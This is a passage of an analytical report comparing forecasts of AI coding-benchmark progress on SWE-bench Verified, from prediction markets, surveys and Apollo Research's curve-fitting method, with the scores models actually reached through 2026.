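Traders' comments suggest that the forecasts fell because progress had slowed. Early in 2025, one trader noted that the top leaderboard score had jumped in December, gained only a couple of points in the first half of January, and then not moved for over 30 days. Another comment put the gain over the previous three months at 2.4 points.

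One trader was more hopeful and thought that some company had already beaten 75% in private or could do so with a couple of months of engineering and no new model. After that, the trader thought, the outcome would depend on how many of the problems were faulty. With 3% faulty, the best score would probably end above 90%, and with 7%, below. In 2025 the best score stayed well short of the ceiling that either share of faulty problems would have set.

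On 30 October 2025, a second market on the same year-end score, Manifold's *Top SWE-Bench Verified score in 2025?*, had 17 traders and an expected score of 85.4%. It implied a 61% chance of a score of 85% or more, compared with 36% in the larger market a day earlier.

| Forecast for the best Verified score of 2025 | Date | People | Central forecast | Chance of 85% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2025 survey | November 2024 to January 2025 | 378 | 88% | over 50% |
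| Metaculus, copy of the survey | Winter 2024–25 | 4 | 77.3% | not listed |
| Metaculus, same question | Winter 2024–25 | 5 | 79.8% | just over 25% |
| Metaculus, Harvard team | 9–17 February 2025 | 10 | 94.2% | over 75% |
| Manifold, cash prizes | 12 February 2025 | 15 | about 86% | 58% |
| Manifold, play money | 29 October 2025 | 51 | about 83% | 36% |
| Manifold, second market | 30 October 2025 | 17 | 85.4% | 61% |
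| **Result** | 31 December 2025 | | **80.9%** | |

### When scores would reach 90% and 95%

On other questions, forecasters predicted when models would reach a given score. Metaculus' *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024) opened on 27 September 2024. On 22 February 2025, it had 13 forecasters and a median forecast of 21 September 2025, with the middle half running from 28 March 2025 to 24 July 2026. Claude Mythos Preview passed 90% in April 2026, more than six months after the median date but within the middle half.

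The lower quartile of the community forecast looks odd. In late February 2025, when the leading entry scored in the mid-60s, the forecast gave a 25% chance of a 90% score within five weeks. Some of the 13 forecasters had probably entered their forecasts in the autumn and never revised them, which the platform allows but doesn't require.

Forecasts on Manifold's *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher* missed in the opposite direction. On 13 December 2025, a few weeks after Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 80.9%, the market's five traders put the probability at 41% for 2026, 23% for 2027, 32% for the following five years combined and 4% for the rest of 2025. The implied average date was December 2027. On 9 May 2026, after Mythos Preview, the probability for 2026 was 82%, with eight traders.

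The first scores of 95% came about a month later. LLM Stats, a site that collects published results, listed Claude Fable 5 at 95.0% on SWE-bench on 14 June 2026, and Anthropic reported 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 the same month. The market's rules accept an entry on the public leaderboard, a peer-reviewed paper on a preprint server or "another credible source". A strict judge might reject scores reported by a model's developer, but Vals AI runs SWE-bench independently, and it had Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol above 95% by 1 September 2026. The right answer therefore appears to be 2026. The December traders had considered it the most likely single year, but they put the chance of a later year above 50%.

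### How much credit the platforms deserve

People kept adding information to these forecasts after the survey had closed, and every platform forecast in the table except the Harvard group's was closer to 80.9% than the survey's 88% was. The correct band was at 59% on the play-money market in October, compared with 24% on the matching real-money market in February. In the 95% market, the price of the 2026 outcome doubled in five months. The survey's respondents saw the same flat leaderboard in early 2025 but could not revise their forecasts.

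There is also a general argument for markets, which is that someone who knows better can profit by correcting a wrong price, whereas a mistaken survey answer stays in the average. Manifold claims that its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. That figure covers every subject on the site, including elections, and is not evidence of how accurate a market with 20 traders is.

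The traders probably did better than the survey mostly because they were forecasting in October, with nine more months of results. By then Anthropic had reported 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with parallel attempts, which was inside the 75–85% band. Someone who assumed the year would end in that band would have been right, but the traders gave it only a 59% chance.

Early forecasts are a fairer comparison, and they differ widely. In the same winter on Metaculus, one group of five people had a median forecast of 79.8% and another group of ten had a median of 94.2%. The cash market's forecast was between the two, close to the survey's. The 14-point gap between the Metaculus groups must come mostly from who was answering, since the question was the same and the leaderboard changed little. The smallest group was the most accurate, but that could easily be luck, because with four or five members a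 single new forecast can move the median a long way, as the 12-point shift in one week suggests.

The platforms' forecasts for 2025 were somewhat better than the survey's, but it is much less clear that they would have been better on the day the survey closed.

### Few traders and small stakes

In late October, the two Manifold markets on the best score of 2025 disagreed enough that a trader could have profited from the gap. A share in "85% or more" cost Ṁ0.36 in the larger market, and a share in "below 85%" cost about Ṁ0.38 in the smaller one. Together they cost about Ṁ0.74 and would have paid Ṁ1 whatever the score, provided that both markets settled on the same one, for a return of about a third in two months. Traders in an active market would soon have closed such a gap.

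The proviso matters because the smaller market accepted developers' announcements, while the larger one relied on AI Digest. A score of 86% that counted only in the smaller market would have made both shares worthless. The prices would have been justified only if the chance of such a split was about one in four, which seems too high. A more likely explanation is that few people were watching both markets. Large purchases would have moved the prices, so the available profit was smaller than it looks.

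Prices within a single market were inconsistent too. A system that solves at least 60% of the problems has also solved at least 50%, so the higher threshold can never be more likely. But on 11 April 2025, Manifold's prices implied a 97% chance of a score of at least 60% and a 95% chance of at least 50%. In the market on assisted systems, they implied a 77% chance of at least 85% and a 72% chance of at least 80%. These errors are only a few points, but they limit how precisely anyone should interpret the prices.

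Very little trading was enough to move the prices. Between 11 and 19 April 2025, the price of a 95% score in the unassisted market fell from 89% to 80%, while the total amount traded in the whole market rose by only Ṁ80, according to Manifold. Manifold gave new users Ṁ1,000 at the time, so one person could have caused the entire drop with less than a tenth of their starting balance.

Another weakness of long-dated markets is that traders gain too little from correcting obvious mistakes. On 22 May 2025, Claude 4 Opus scored 73.2% on the official leaderboard, so the best score of the year could no longer end below 70%. On 10 July, the Manifold price still implied a 6% chance of that outcome. A trader in the comments called betting against it very safe for anyone with capital, but the profit was only about 6% for tying up mana until the end of the year, and most people had better uses for it.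 Even on 30 October the price was 1.3%. In May 2026, the market on 95% still had 2025 at 1.2%, more than four months after that year had ended. Prices of a few per cent in markets like these are best read as zero.

Cash did no better than play money in one small test. The cash version of the market attracted 15 traders and 314 units of sweepcash, and one user complained that bets were limited to pennies until Manifold supplied more funds. Stakes probably matter less than the number of interested people. Metaculus' *When will models hit 97.5% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024) had the fewest participants, with one forecaster when Metaculus annulled it on 12 November 2024, about six weeks after it opened.

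Some of the traders are also bots, which can act on poor information. In Manifold's *Will Claude Sonnet 5 exceed 85% on SWE-bench verified?*, a bot bought at 36% in March 2026, citing a current score of 82.1% for Sonnet 5. That figure is doubtful because an April 2026 SWE-bench ranking of eight leading models omits Sonnet 5, although 82.1% would have placed it third. The market had 17 or 18 traders, including the bot, and its price was 52% on 19 April, according to Manifold, and 61% on 9 May.

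### Rules that changed or left gaps

The larger market on 2025 had the best-drafted rules, copied from AI Digest. They barred pass@k scores and capped the computing cost at what a human would be paid for the same task. They also let the judge adjust or disqualify a score if there was evidence that contamination (benchmark problems or solutions in the training data) had raised it substantially.

Rules like these still leave a lot to the judge. AI Digest settled on 80.9%, below the 82% Anthropic had reported for Sonnet 4.5, so it evidently did not count the score from parallel attempts. It also revised its plans for other questions in the survey. In *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), AI Digest expected to settle a question about chemical, biological and nuclear risk as ambiguous, because OpenAI had replaced the framework the question relied on. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters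 predict 2025 AI progress?* lists the same question as a yes. The OSWorld result rose from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI had published. An upward revision of that size on SWE-bench Verified would have changed the winning band.

Other markets used different sources for scores. Manifold's *Best Lab on SWE-Bench Verified EOY 2025*, which had 11 traders and settled on Anthropic on 31 January 2026, relied on developers' press releases. The smaller market on the year's best score accepted official announcements but excluded combinations of different approaches. Its bands ran from 70 to 84% and from 85 to 95%, so a score of 84.6%, which is possible on a 500-problem benchmark, would have fallen in neither.

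The benchmark's versions also caused trouble. The creator of Manifold's *Will an AI SWE model score higher than 50% on SWE-bench*, a market about 2024, proposed moving it off the full set unless a majority of traders objected. The change could have left people who had already bought shares with a bet on an easier test. In Manifold's *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) achieve over 50% resolution rate*, it was unclear which model would count, and the criteria for deciding included a poll of the creator's Twitter followers.

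Traders also argued about whether a score was genuine. After Cognition announced Devin's result, one trader called it misleading because the company had tested on a subset made up only of pull requests. Others replied that every SWE-bench problem comes from a pull request, and that Cognition had used a random quarter of the set, as was done for GPT-4 on the benchmark's own leaderboard. The first trader conceded that they might be right. The 4% and 8% thresholds had clearly been met by then, and the first trader, who ran the unassisted market, promised to settle them within a few days, but about half a year later someone was still asking for the settlement.

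In February 2026, after OpenAI had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified, a trader asked the creator of the Sonnet 5 market what would happen if the benchmark disappeared or changed its name. The creator added a rule that the market would settle as no if Sonnet 5 passed 85% only on a renamed version. The bot that bought at 36% put the chance of a no for such reasons at 10 to 15%. By that estimate, the price partly reflected doubt about whether anyone would keep publishing the score.

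## What statistical models predicted

A few researchers fitted curves to past results and extended them, whereas survey respondents and market traders rely on judgment. The assumptions behind the fitted curves are explicit, so when a forecast misses, it is often possible to find the assumption that failed.

The most careful statistical forecast for SWE-bench Verified is *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark, Scheurer and Hobbhahn), published on 24 February 2025 by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The paper predicted that in January 2026 the best models would solve 54% of the problems in a simple scaffold and 87% in the best publicly known scaffolds. The 54% was far too low and the 87% somewhat too high, probably for the same reason.

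### From release date to solve rate

The method predicts how highly people will rate the best chat model at a future date, then converts that rating into a solve rate.

The ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where a user types a request, reads answers from two models and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons. For the best model at time t, the researchers assumed a straight line:

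Elo(t) = a + b·t

Here b is the number of points that the leading rating gains per year. The next step is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, from the rating to the solve rate p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c + d·Elo)))

The constants c and d come from models that have both an Elo rating and a benchmark score. Putting the first formula into the second gives:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = (c + d·a) + (d·b)·t

So the log-odds of the solve rate rise linearly, by d·b a year. A sigmoid fitted directly to release dates has the same shape, and using Elo only changes which data the forecast uses. Few leading models had SWE-bench Verified scores in early 2025, but many had Elo ratings, so the time trend could be fitted to more models. Apollo Research says this partly makes up for its small sample.

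The straight line assumes that leading models keep gaining Elo at the same pace. The sigmoid assumes that a given gain in Elo always brings the same gain in log-odds, however the developer achieved it. The second assumption is more doubtful, because a developer could train a model intensively on repairing code, and its SWE-bench score would rise sharply while people chatting with it noticed little difference. The research proposal *Towards Tractable and High-Resolution Agent Capability Forecasting* raises a similar objection, that Elo ratings may capture the behaviour of agents poorly.

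The sigmoid also has a ceiling of 100%, which assumes that every problem is solvable. Faulty tests would make the forecasts too high near the top, but the assumption caused little error. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% in Vals AI's run, so at most about 3% of the problems were out of reach, although a model that had memorised the official fixes might pass even a faulty problem.

### The test on older models

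Before forecasting, the researchers backtested six methods, applying each to past data and comparing its predictions with known results. They used 38 language models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download.

Each of the six methods starts from either a model's release date or the amount of computation used in its initial training, then predicts the benchmark score directly, through Elo, or through a number called PC-1. PC-1 summarises a table of many models' scores on many benchmarks. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so this single number accounts for about 80% of the variation in the table.

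The route from release date through Elo had an average error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 8.2 for the best method. Apollo Research chose the slightly less accurate route because release dates and Elo ratings are usually public. Developers often keep the training computation of their leading models secret, and PC-1 requires scores obtained with comparable prompts. The extra 1.3 points of error seem acceptable for a method that works on the models of interest.

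The backtest supports the SWE-bench forecasts less than it seems to, because the leaderboard's benchmarks consist of written questions that a model answers in text, without searching a repository or running a program. Scaffolds hardly affect scores on those questions, but they had made an enormous difference on SWE-bench. The 9.5 points are best read as the error to expect when the way models are used doesn't change.

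### Two forecasts for two levels of effort

Apollo Research drew two curves to account for scaffolds. For the "low-elicitation" curve, it ran 17 models in its own simple scaffold, which let a model call tools to work on the repository. It did little to optimise the scaffold and used no extra computation to improve answers. For the "high-elicitation" curve, it used the highest publicly reported scores.

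The same model solved 33% of the problems with the simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. Builders of public systems had spent months improving tools and prompts for this benchmark, and some of their systems made more than one pass over a problem, so the 29-point gap reflects both engineering and computation.

The table compares the forecasts with the actual results. The row for RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research tasks, is not a like-for-like comparison because the forecast assumed a simple scaffold, while the result is the best score from any system.

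| Forecast of February 2025 | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verified, best public scaffold, January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% |
| Verified, simple scaffold, January 2026 | 54% | 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent |
| Verified reaches 90%, best public scaffold | about March 2026 | April 2026 |
| Verified reaches 90%, simple scaffold | January 2028 | by September 2026 |
| Cybench, best public scaffold, January 2026 | 66% | 82% |
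| RE-Bench, simple scaffold, January 2026 | 0.73 | 1.13 |

Elsewhere, the paper gives 55% and 85% for the same two forecasts on Verified. The difference is too small to change any conclusion, but it affects the size of the error at the top end.

### The 87% forecast

The 87% forecast was about 6 points above Claude Opus 4.5's 80.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 82% with parallel attempts arguably belongs in the comparison too, because the high-elicitation curve used the highest public scores, including those from systems that make several attempts. The paper's other figure of 85% was 3 points above that score. Both misses are within the average error of the backtest.

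The forecast of when scores would reach 90% was more accurate. Apollo Research expected it around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Claude Mythos Preview passed 90% in April 2026. Two days before Apollo Research published its forecast, the median forecast on Metaculus for the same milestone was 21 September 2025, before that interval began.

Some of this accuracy is luck. The best score passed 90% in a single jump, so the date depended on when Anthropic was ready to announce one model. The interval comes from bootstrapping, which means resampling the data 10,000 times, refitting the curve each time and measuring the spread of the results. It reflects the uncertainty from having few models, but not the possibility that developers change how they train them.

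The researchers expected such a change to raise scores. They had fitted almost all the curves to models that improved mainly through larger initial training, and developers were starting to rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeds. Some of the researchers therefore thought that even the 87% forecast might be too low. It was too high for SWE-bench Verified, but on Cybench, the test of hacking skills, the best score at the end of 2025 was 16 points above the high forecast.

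### Was the simple-scaffold forecast really so wrong?

The 54% forecast was about 23 points too low compared with the top score in the SWE-bench team's "Bash Only" ranking, 76.8% by Claude Opus 4.5 (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). But that ranking uses mini-SWE-agent rather than the simple scaffold that Apollo Research built, so the comparison needs some checking.

Three other models in the same ranking also beat the forecast by at least 15 points. GPT-5.2 scored 72.8%, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 70.8%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, scored 70.0%. All three came out in 2025, so they were available by the forecast date. Vals AI independently measured Opus 4.5 at 76.4%, which supports its top score in the ranking.

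The difference in computation is more serious. Most entries in the ranking, including Opus 4.5, used a "high reasoning" setting. Apollo Research's simple scaffold used no additional computation of this kind, and Apollo said that its method did not account for it. The 54% forecast may have been less wrong for models that do not reason at length, but such models were already disappearing from the top of the ranking. As a forecast of how the best models would score in early 2026 with an ordinary scaffold, it was much too low.

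The remaining question is how much better mini-SWE-agent is than the scaffold Apollo Research used. SWE-bench says that it does not tune mini-SWE-agent to reach higher scores and makes only general fixes and clarifications to the prompt. Even so, the people who maintain it built the benchmark, and they know where models misunderstand the task. The log-odds scale gives a rough idea of how much this could matter:

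- In late 2024, the gap between the simple scaffold (33%) and the best public one (62.2%) was 1.21 in log-odds.
- The gap between the forecast of 54% and the 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent is 1.04.
- For the forecast to have been right, mini-SWE-agent would have to be better than the old simple scaffold by 1.04, which is 86% of the way to the best public system of 2024.

This is hard to believe of a scaffold that offers only a command line and submits a single attempt, but mini-SWE-agent probably gives some advantage. If it covered half the distance, Opus 4.5 would have scored about 64% in the old scaffold, and the forecast would have been 10 points too low instead of 23. The miss was probably between those two figures, and larger than the miss at the top.

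### How the scaffold gap closed

The two forecasts assumed that scaffold effort would matter at least as much in 2026 as it had in 2024. The gap between 54% and 87% is 1.74 in log-odds, wider than the 1.21 that Apollo Research started from, but the actual gap nearly vanished. The table compares one model's scores in a simpler and a more elaborate scaffold at different times.

| Period | Model | Simpler scaffold | More elaborate scaffold | Gap in log-odds |
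|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24, on Lite | GPT-4 | 2.7% | 28.3% | 2.65 |
| Late 2024 | Same model in both | 33% | 62.2% | 1.21 |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 80.9% | 0.25 |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 85.8% | −0.25 |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The GPT-4 row uses the Lite version of the benchmark, and its simpler scaffold was much weaker than those in later rows, so some of the narrowing came from improvements in the simple scaffolds. The negative gap in the last row may be partly due to the shorter runs in Claude Code. Still, these differences cannot entirely explain a decline from 2.65 to about zero.

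The most likely reason is that developers trained models to do what scaffolds used to help them do. In 2024, scaffold designers had to guide models through the stages of a repair, such as finding the right file, reproducing the bug, running the tests and trying again after a failure. A model trained on thousands of programming tasks, with a reward for passing the tests, tends to go through these stages unprompted. It still needs the scaffold to provide access to the repository and a way to run commands. Even the minimal scaffold mini-SWE-agent changed to suit such models. Version 1 extracted commands from the model's text, while version 2 uses tool calling, a structured format for requesting actions.

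This explains both misses reasonably well. The high curve was based on scores from a period when models and scaffolds were improving together, and the scaffold gains could not continue for long. The low curve kept the scaffold fixed and so excluded those gains, but developers then built much of that progress into the models, which raised scores with every scaffold. On this account, Apollo Research was right that reinforcement learning on agent tasks would push scores above its curves, and most of the gain went to the simple scaffold.

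The timing also fits. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates a single capability score for each model from its results on many benchmarks, notes that every model to raise the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Apollo Research's curves were based almost entirely on non-reasoning models. The capability score could also plausibly replace Elo as the middle step in a forecast, because it does not depend on chat users' votes. The paper's extrapolation puts the best model at about 4.4 units by October 2028, a rise of 1.8 units over three years and double the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The paper calls this forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend.

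### Simpler curves

Other people fitted a curve directly to SWE-bench scores, sometimes very casually. One of the earliest examples is a comment on the LessWrong forum under *On Devin*, a post about the March 2024 launch of Cognition's agent. A reader had bet a friend at even odds that some agent would solve at least 80% of SWE-bench within six months. When this began to look hopeless, another commenter replied that the idea was right and only the timing was off. This commenter had fitted a polynomial to past scores by model release date, which gave "≥80% by November 2025", and called this "very naive". The comment must date from the summer of 2024, probably August, because it mentions Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June, and the bettor answered that about a month remained.

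The extrapolation's apparent accuracy is largely a coincidence, even though Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on Verified in November 2025. Verified, a cleaner version of SWE-bench, was at most a few weeks old when the comment appeared, so the fitted scores almost certainly came from earlier versions. The best score on the full set was then about 20%, and 80% may not be possible on that set. Another commenter in the thread had raised this objection to the original bet, pointing out that the hidden tests often expect a particular method name that the issue never mentions. After paying, the person who lost the bet agreed that SWE-bench was so broken that winning had probably been impossible.

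A polynomial is also a bad curve for forecasting scores because it eventually rises above 100% or turns back down. It can be accurate for a year or so, but the method gives no way to tell when it will stop working. Fitting it to a period of fast progress adds to the risk. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the research group METR, the length of task that models could complete on SWE-bench Verified doubled about every 70 days from late 2023 through 2024, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

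Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, used a more sensible curve. It fits a sigmoid over time to the scores of models that were plausibly the best when they came out, and ignores everything else, including training computation and data. The best score was around 70% when Epoch AI wrote the report in 2025. The report concludes that on current trends AI will be able to fix software issues autonomously by 2030. Models solved SWE-bench Verified four years before then, though 2030 was the horizon of the whole report and not a predicted date for this benchmark.

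Epoch AI also considered whether faulty problems might keep scores below 100%. It correctly expected this to make little difference to the fit, because most scores were still well below any such ceiling. For the same reason, the scores were not enough to locate the ceiling. A curve that levels off at 90% and one that levels off at 100% can fit scores up to 70% about equally well but give quite different forecasts for later scores. Estimating the ceiling from the data would also have been risky. An estimate made in February 2026, after three months of scores near 81%, could easily have been in the low 80s, but Mythos Preview scored 93.9% two months later.

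Some curves rest more on judgement than on fitting to data. *SWE-Bench Progression Timeline*, a personal web page written when Opus 4.5 led with 80.9%, projected that Claude Opus models would reach 98% by mid-2027. Its curve gives 60% weight to the growth of computing capacity on Nvidia's product roadmap and 40% to the growth in how much text models can take in at once, with gains shrinking near 100%. No obvious evidence supports those weights. The projection was probably too slow, as Vals AI reported Opus 5 at 97.0% by September 2026.

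The latest fit, in *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (August 2026), is a straight line through the log-odds of Verified scores from October 2024 to July 2026, nearly the benchmark's whole history. It shows the odds of solving a problem growing about 5.8-fold a year. Apollo Research's simple-scaffold forecasts, 54% in January 2026 and 90% two years later, imply odds growing only about 2.8-fold a year.

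The 87% forecast was also close to the long-run trend in the fit, although the actual score at the end of 2025 was well below that trend. If the odds grow 5.8-fold a year from the 49% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored in October 2024, the score reaches about 89% at the end of 2025 and 95% in late July 2026, when Opus 5 scored 96.0%. This comparison relies on hindsight, since the fit includes scores from after the deadline, and it mixes developers' own figures with independent ones. It does suggest that a straight line in log-odds described two years of progress fairly well but predicted individual months poorly.

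The same paper predicted that SWE-bench Verified would saturate within roughly a year. Vals AI archived the benchmark as saturated soon afterwards.

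## Were the forecasts too slow or too fast?

People draw opposite lessons from the record of AI forecasting. Some conclude that forecasters keep underestimating AI, so that events soon overtake most of what they publish. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that respondents in a 2022 tournament expected lower scores on three well-known benchmarks than language models later achieved. Others conclude from SWE-bench Verified that forecasters expect progress too soon, because Amodei, *AI 2027* and the median respondent to the AI 2025 survey all predicted scores for 2025 that no system reached until April 2026.

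The survey's respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified but underestimated AI companies' revenue. Epoch AI reports that the median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, just over half the actual $30.4 billion.

Some SWE-bench forecasts look too slow or too fast depending on which score one takes as the result.

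### Which score counts

A Manifold market on whether an AI model would score above 50% on SWE-bench in 2024 resolved to no on 1 January 2025. That was correct for the full benchmark, where the top score was 29.38%. The answer would have been yes for SWE-bench Verified, where the top score rose from 49% in late October to about 55% at the start of December and about 62% at the end of the year.

The market's creator had proposed switching to SWE-bench Verified, but the settlement implies that the market stayed with the full set. A trader who lost money betting on yes may have judged the pace of progress quite well and been wrong mainly about which version would count.

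The forecasts on Metaculus' *When will models hit 75% on SWE-Bench* (2024) were closer, about seven weeks too slow. The question opened on 16 August 2024, and a later edit to its title specified the Verified version. In February 2025 the median of its nine forecasters was 29 July 2025, and the last median, from eleven forecasters, was 2 August. Metaculus gives 12 June 2025 as the date when models reached 75%.

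But the AI Futures Project gives 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1 in August, as the best score of mid-2025. By that count, nobody had reached 75% even by the end of the summer. Metaculus most likely followed the public leaderboard instead. Aaron Staley, a reader commenting on *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, put the top leaderboard score at about 75.2% on 1 July 2025 and estimated that entries appeared about three weeks after submission. That is consistent with an entry submitted around 12 June. Leaderboard entries are complete systems, some of which make several attempts and choose one, while Opus 4.1's 74.5% is a developer's figure for a single model. The two scores are less than a point apart, or three to four problems, but fall on either side of 75%.

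Other ways of counting give still other dates:

- Claude Sonnet 4 scored 80.2% in May 2025 when Anthropic ran attempts in parallel and let a learned scoring function choose among them. On this count the forecasters' median date was more than two months late.
- GPT-5 scored 74.9% in August, but on 477 problems. If the 23 missing problems counted as failures, it would have scored 71.5%.
- Among developers' single-attempt scores, Anthropic's 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, reported on 29 September, was clearly above the line. On this count the median date was almost two months early.

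The forecasters' numbers were also rough, since their last combined distribution gave a 5.1% probability to dates before 14 August 2024, two days before the question opened.

Binksmith and colleagues, who ran the AI 2025 survey, faced a similar choice over o3's 71.7%, and rejected it because they considered it a best-of-five result. The rule is sensible, because a programmer at work cannot use the hidden tests to pick the best of five repairs. Whether it applied to o3 depends on whether they described OpenAI's method correctly.

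The survey's rule is less clear about parallel attempts. It bars a system from having several answers graded, but a scoring function that picks one answer without access to the hidden tests is not a grader in this sense. Anthropic's 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which relied on such a function, could therefore reasonably have counted if it met the cost limit. Counting it would have reduced the survey's error from about 7 points to 6.

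The fairest approach is to judge each forecast by its own rules. If the forecaster gave none, a reasonable default is the best single-attempt score on Verified reported by a developer, because developers publish this score for most models and extra attempts are least likely to inflate it.

### Where did *AI 2027* start from?

How much of a predicted rise took place depends as much on the starting score as on the final one. *AI 2027* forecast 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 without giving a starting score, although it gave one, 38%, for OSWorld, the computer-use test in the neighbouring footnote. Readers have since had at least four starting scores to choose from for SWE-bench Verified. The table compares each with the 74.5% that the AI Futures Project takes as the result.

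| Starting score | What it is | Rise needed for 85% | Actual rise | Share achieved, in points | Share achieved, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | AI Futures Project's figure | 13.0 | 2.5 | 19% | 16% |
| 70.3% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, parallel attempts | 14.7 | 4.2 | 29% | 24% |
| 65% | Top leaderboard entry, March 2025 | 20.0 | 9.5 | 48% | 41% |
| 62.4% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, single attempt | 22.6 | 12.1 | 54% | 46% |

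The AI Futures Project's 72% is presumably o3's 71.7%, rounded. Comparing it with Opus 4.1's single-attempt score makes progress look slower than it was, because o3's score was a best-of-five result. Lifland had helped run the survey whose organizers excluded the score for that reason. There is still a case for using it, since the o3 preview was public when the scenario came out and the group would have had it in mind.

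*Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* used 65%, Augment Agent's score, as the starting point. Staley listed the two Claude 3.7 Sonnet figures without choosing between them. He argued that the scenario should have stated its starting point, because a rise of about 15 points in four months is a very different prediction from a rise of 22.6.

Comparing scores of the same kind removes most of the disagreement:

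- Single attempts rose from 62.4% to 74.5%, which is 54% of the predicted gain.
- The leaderboard rose from 65% to about 75.2%, or 51%.
- Parallel attempts rose from 70.3% to 80.2%, or 67%.

So progress was between half and two thirds as fast as predicted, close to the 0.65 multiplier that the AI Futures Project found across all its predictions. The 19% figure comes largely from mixing two kinds of score. The forecast was still too fast by all of these measures.

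The deadline was also unclear. Lifland explained in a comment under the same post that "mid-2025" meant the end of August, because the scenario's dates refer to the end of each period, and he agreed that the middle of the year was a natural reading. The score was around 75% on both dates, but the choice between them changes the length of the delay by two months.

Simple extrapolation would have led to much the same forecast. Staley listed the single-attempt scores of successive Claude Sonnet models, three of which were available when *AI 2027* appeared: 33.4% in June 2024, 49.0% in October and 62.3% in February 2025. The calculation goes as follows:

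- The average gain from June to February was 3.6 points a month.
- Six more months at that pace give 84% for August 2025.
- A straight line in log-odds through the June and February scores gives 80% for August and 88% for December.

*AI 2027*'s forecast of 85% is close to the straight-line trend in percentage points, and the survey's 88% matches the one in log-odds, although the survey closed before the February score came out. Neither forecast was extreme given recent progress. Staley extended the trend through Sonnet 4's 72.7% in May and got about 83% for the end of August, but he rightly set that trend aside and doubted that any model would reach 85% in time. He thought a new Claude was unlikely by then, and the larger Opus model did no better than Sonnet, which suggested that the remaining problems were hard.

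### The errors side by side

In February 2026 the best score was still below every prominent forecast for 2025. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) put the record at 80.9% on 23 February, up from 74.9% six months earlier. On 7 April Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, so the record passed 85%, 88% and 90% on the same day.

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. If only generally available models count, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 85% on 16 April with a score of 87.6%, according to van Weelie (2026) in *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.7*. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* lists 83% as the best score in its own runs, which would mean that no model has reached 85% yet. Epoch AI has probably not run the strongest later models, since Vals AI measured Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%.

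The next table gives three measures of error. The error in points is the forecast minus the result, so a plus sign means that the forecast was too high. The share of the gain is

(L(result) − L(start)) / (L(forecast) − L(start)),

where L is the log-odds. A share below 100% means that progress was slower than forecast. The last column shows how much earlier or later than forecast the named score arrived.

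For the survey, L (the log-odds of the score) is 0.20 at the starting score of 55%, 1.99 at the forecast of 88% and 1.44 at the result of 80.9%. The realized gain in L was therefore 1.24/1.79, or 69%, of the forecast gain. That share falls to 48% if the starting score is o3's 71.7%, and to 63% if it is the official 62% from late December.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast | Result | Error in points | Share of log-odds gain (start) | Arrival of the named score |
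|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | November 2024 | 90% in a year | 80.9% | +9.1 | 66% (50%) | 5 months late |
| AI 2025 survey | November 2024 to January 2025 | 88% by end of 2025 | 80.9% | +7.1 | 69% (55%) or 48% (71.7%) | 3 months late |
| Metaculus, 4 people | Winter 2024–25 | 77.3% by end of 2025 | 80.9% | −3.6 | 130% (62%) | 1 month early |
| Metaculus, 5 people | Winter 2024–25 | 79.8% by end of 2025 | 80.9% | −1.1 | 108% (62%) | 1 month early |
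| Metaculus, Harvard team | February 2025 | 94.2% by end of 2025 | 80.9% | +13.3 | 39% (64.6%) | 5 months late |
| Manifold, cash market | February 2025 | about 86% by end of 2025 | 80.9% | +5.1 | 69% (64.6%) | 3 months late |
| Apollo Research, best scaffold | February 2025 | 87% in January 2026 | 80.9% | +6.1 | 65% (64.6%) | 2 months late |
| Apollo Research, simple scaffold | February 2025 | 54% in January 2026 | 76.8% | −22.8 | 219% (33%) | at least 16 months early, for 90% |
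| Metaculus, date of 90% | February 2025 | 21 September 2025 | 7 April 2026 | | | 6 months late |
| Metaculus, date of 75% | February 2025 | 29 July 2025 | 12 June 2025 | | | 7 weeks early |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | 85% by end of August 2025 | 74.5% | +10.5 | 16% (72%) to 46% (62.4%) | 7 months late |
| Manifold, date of 95% | December 2025 | about March 2027 | June 2026 | | | 9 months early |

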